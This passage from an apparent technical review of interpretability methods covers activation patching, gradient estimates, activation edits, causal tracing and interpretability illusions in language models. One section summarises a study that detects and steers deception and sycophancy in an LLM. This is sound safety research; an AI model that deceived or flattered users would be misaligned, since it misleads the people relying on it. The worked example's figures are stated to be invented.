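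x + (the head's prompted output − the head's baseline output)

where x is the network's baseline input, and keeps the direct input of every other component free of the change. If the persona appears, this connection is enough by itself. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has more than 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers, so path patching is practical only once other tests have produced a short list.

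Even the ordinary grid can be large. With 32 layers and 200 tokens, it takes 6,400 patched runs for each prompt. A gradient gives a rough estimate of all of them at once. Let F(h) be the output score when the activation at some layer and position is h, and let Δ be the natural change there. Then

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ ∇F(h) · Δ

where ∇F(h) measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each entry of h. One backward pass through the model yields the gradient for every layer and position.

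The estimate is poor when the score doesn't change linearly with the activation. For example, if F(h) = h² and a patch moves h from 0 to 2, the score rises by 4, but the gradient at 0 predicts no change. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead take the gradient halfway between the two activations, which correctly predicts 4 here and in general has an error that shrinks with the cube of the size of Δ. But the halfway gradient needs a separate run for every place in the grid, which loses most of the saving in computation. An experimenter can use the ordinary gradient to choose candidates and then run the actual patches on those. The score must also vary smoothly, so the log probability of a prompted reply is suitable, but not a count of doctor-like replies.

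### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A 32-layer model answers as a doctor in 10% of its replies without an instruction to do so and in 80% with it. A steering vector at layer 16 has failed, and the experimenter wants to know where the instruction has its effect.

The experimenter patches activations at either the last prompt token or all shared positions, meaning every token of the question and the reply. The activations for the reply come from a second copy of the model, which has the instruction and reads the same reply as it is generated. In the last test, the instruction is in the prompt, but no later token can attend to it in layers 17 to 26.

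| Test | Doctor replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch layer 16, last prompt token | 12% | (12 − 10) / 70 = 0.03 recovered |
| Patch layer 16, all shared positions | 24% | (24 − 10) / 70 = 0.20 recovered |
| Patch layer 26, all shared positions | 66% | (66 − 10) / 70 = 0.80 recovered |
| Instruction present, attention blocked in layers 17 to 26 | 31% | (80 − 31) / 70 = 0.70 lost |

The last prompt token carries almost nothing useful at layer 16, though 100 replies per test are too few to distinguish 12% from 10%. Copying all the shared positions at that layer recovers more, but still only a fifth of the effect.

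Comparing the patches at layers 16 and 26 shows that most of the signal enters in layers 17 to 26. After the patch at layer 16, these layers process the same question and reply activations as in the prompted run, but they can't read the instruction. If they only had to develop a signal that was already there, patching layer 16 would work as well as patching layer 26. The rise from 0.20 at layer 16 to 0.80 at layer 26 therefore comes from what they read from the instruction. The blocking test, which starts from a successful prompt, supports this. When layers 17 to 26 can't read the instruction, the model loses 0.70 of the effect.

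The exact shares are less certain, because a behaviour rate does not necessarily rise in proportion to the signal. Converting the rates to log odds changes the recovered effects to 0.06, 0.29 and 0.80, and the loss from blocking to 0.61. These values still support the conclusion, but a little less strongly. Blocking layers 17 to 21 and 22 to 26 separately would narrow the range further.

The first row of the table resembles Xu's one-layer persona patch. Xu does not establish which combination of layers and positions would reproduce the persona.

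### An edit that changes the next step

Shih and colleagues found a place where a model stores a value and a route by which it uses that value. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, on a puzzle with a starting state and a list of moves. The model writes down the state after every move. Part of the state depends only on which moves have been made, but one hidden bit also depends on their order. They used two versions of the puzzle, one based on the quaternion group and the other on the dihedral group of order eight.

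The experimenters changed the activation z at layer 12, at the token where the model had written the hidden bit:

z′ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the mean activation for the current state s, and s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped. The projection Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584 dimensions, so the edit is low-rank. The written text stayed the same.

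If the model computes from this activation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in the quaternion puzzle and 91% in the dihedral one, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. When the experimenters kept the edit but changed the next move, the result usually changed to match. They also inserted an activation from another run in which the following state was different. In the quaternion puzzle, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the other run's continuation only 20%, so the edit supplied a state to compute from rather than a ready-made answer.

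A probe could not have established this. The token spells out the hidden bit, so the bit was perfectly readable there in every version of the model. But the same edit had no such effect in the original model or in one trained to give only the final answer.

To find the route, Shih and colleagues disabled 38 candidate components one at a time, including some attention edges (one token's attention to another at a particular layer). They measured how much more often the model followed the edited state than the original one. In the quaternion puzzle, one edge at layer 22 accounted for 94% of this difference, and no other candidate for more than 15%. Disabling a matching edge to the visible part of the state barely reduced the difference, and restoring the layer-22 edge brought it back.

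The dihedral puzzle had no such bottleneck. The best single edge accounted for 24% of the effect, and four edges at layers 19, 22, 23 and 25 together accounted for 68.7%. Shih and colleagues had set in advance a threshold of 70% for a strong result, so they call this one partial. Still, the four edges accounted for more of the effect than almost all of 1,000 random sets of four. A value can therefore be carried in a small part of one activation even when the model uses it through several layers.

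Ordinary steering also worked in the quaternion puzzle, but in a different way. A function vector produced the desired next state in 64.3% of new cases, although only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that holds the hidden bit. Someone who saw only the steering score might have mistaken this vector for the stored value.

The puzzle was unusually easy to study because its rules determine what should happen after every edit, and because training made the model write its state down. A doctor persona has no such rules, so similar evidence would be much harder to get.

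### Separate layers for detection and steering

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception, awareness of high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the layers for detection and steering independently. For detection, they used the layer where a difference-of-means probe best separated the examples. For steering, they measured the effect of adding each layer's own vector and chose the five adjacent layers with the largest total effect.

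| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steered layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11 to 15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6 to 10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6 to 10 |

For two of the three behaviours, the layer where a probe read the behaviour best came nine or ten layers after the steered window. For deception, the best layer matched the window, but this may be partly luck, because the probe was almost perfect at every layer from 11 to 20 and the rule was to choose the earliest of the best-scoring layers.

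The steering effect has the same form as the recovered effect, but it measures the model's judgement of a transcript. The model reads a conversation without the behaviour and answers whether the behaviour is present. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the score is

(D steered − D without the behaviour) / (D with the behaviour − D without the behaviour)

The windows chosen this way often had little influence on what the model wrote. On real conversations from outside the training data, steering towards high stakes moved the judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap, but a second model's rating of the replies, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, one setting moved the judgement in the wrong direction while the rating of the replies rose from about 1 to 9.71. The text at that setting was poor, with a coherence rating of 2.88.

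A search that scores judgements can therefore select the wrong layers for changing behaviour. The steering may also have been too strong. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each layer's vector to cover the whole gap between the two classes and then added all five, which could apply the same change several times.

### Whether patching finds the best layer to change

Many experimenters use patching to decide where to steer. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of positive and negative sentiment, takes its steering vectors from the layer that patching ranks highest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt this practice, although its experiments edited weights instead of activations.

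They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model could no longer give the right answer, and then restored feed-forward outputs from the clean run, five layers at a time. The tracing effect was the probability of the right answer that this recovered. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model give a false answer.

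Facts with larger tracing effects at a layer were no easier to edit there. At layer 6, the usual choice for this method, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% may mostly reflect the failure at the last layer. But they found much the same with other editing methods, measures and models. They also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer after noise was added to the subject. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of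 layer still predicted it much better.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar mismatch for steering. They took the vector from the best patching layer and added it at layer 2 or 3, where patching had switched the answer in only 1% to 9% of cases. On new test cases, the vector worked at least as well at the early layer as at its original layer in all four models, although the advantage was statistically significant only in Mistral (45.1% versus 32.4%). In most of the models, steering tended to work less well at layers where patching had more effect, with rank correlations from −0.67 to −0.98.

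The mismatch makes sense if information about the date has not yet reached the last token at layer 2. A patch there copies an activation that contains almost nothing about the date, whereas a vector from a later layer adds that information early. The size of the vector could also be part of the explanation. The residual stream usually has a smaller norm in early layers, so the same vector changes it more, and the random vectors in the comparison were added only at the late layer, so they don't rule this out.

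Other work has found patching useful for choosing where to steer. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering only the layers identified by patching matched the requested concept better than steering all layers, when both preserved the original sound equally well. Restricting a method that changes weights to the same layers made it clearly worse, which fits the result of Hase and colleagues. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) estimated which parts of a language model contribute to a fact and got its best results by steering ranges of layers that matched the estimates. But those ranges were wide, such as layers 13 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B, so they are weak evidence that this approach can identify a single layer to steer.

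### Directions that do more than the whole activation

Patching a whole activation doesn't show which direction in it matters, so some experimenters copy only one component. If d is a direction of length 1 and Δ is the difference between the two runs' activations, the patch is

h′ = h + (d · Δ) d

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching an activation along one direction can change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a simple example in which an activation has two numbers. Changing the prompt changes the first by 1 but doesn't change the second, and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole activation from one prompt to the other therefore doesn't change the output. But a patch along the diagonal, d = (1, 1)/√2, adds ½ to both numbers, so the output changes by ½. The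 diagonal appears to carry the behaviour only because it combines the first number, which doesn't affect the output, with the second, which the prompt doesn't change.

Makelov and colleagues test for this by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching along what remains. In the example, only the second number remains, and the effect disappears because the prompt never changes that number. If the effect had stayed about the same, it would have been evidence against the illusion.

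In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz have since tested learned directions in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search, which trains the direction d so that the patch produces the other run's answer. On the movie reviews, a direction at the last layer moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer 3.0 times as far as copying the whole activation did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

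A part can do more than the whole because the rest of the activation pushes the output back. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the prompt's average change lies at an angle θ to the direction that the output responds to, the best single direction can exceed the whole by a factor of about

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 80°, this is 3.4. Training that rewards an ever larger effect tends to find such a direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained for the natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared, which supports Wu and colleagues' point about training. But the original warning also holds up, because some learned directions inside the network had an effect at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly by changing what later tokens attended to.

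The difference of means is less prone to this problem because it is computed without using the model's output. Under the assumptions behind the formula, patching along it has about the same effect as copying the whole activation. For a direction trained to maximise a behaviour, the experimenter should also patch the whole activation at the same layer and positions and compare the two effects. If the trained direction has a much larger effect, the excess probably comes from how the direction was trained and is not evidence that the model carries the behaviour there.
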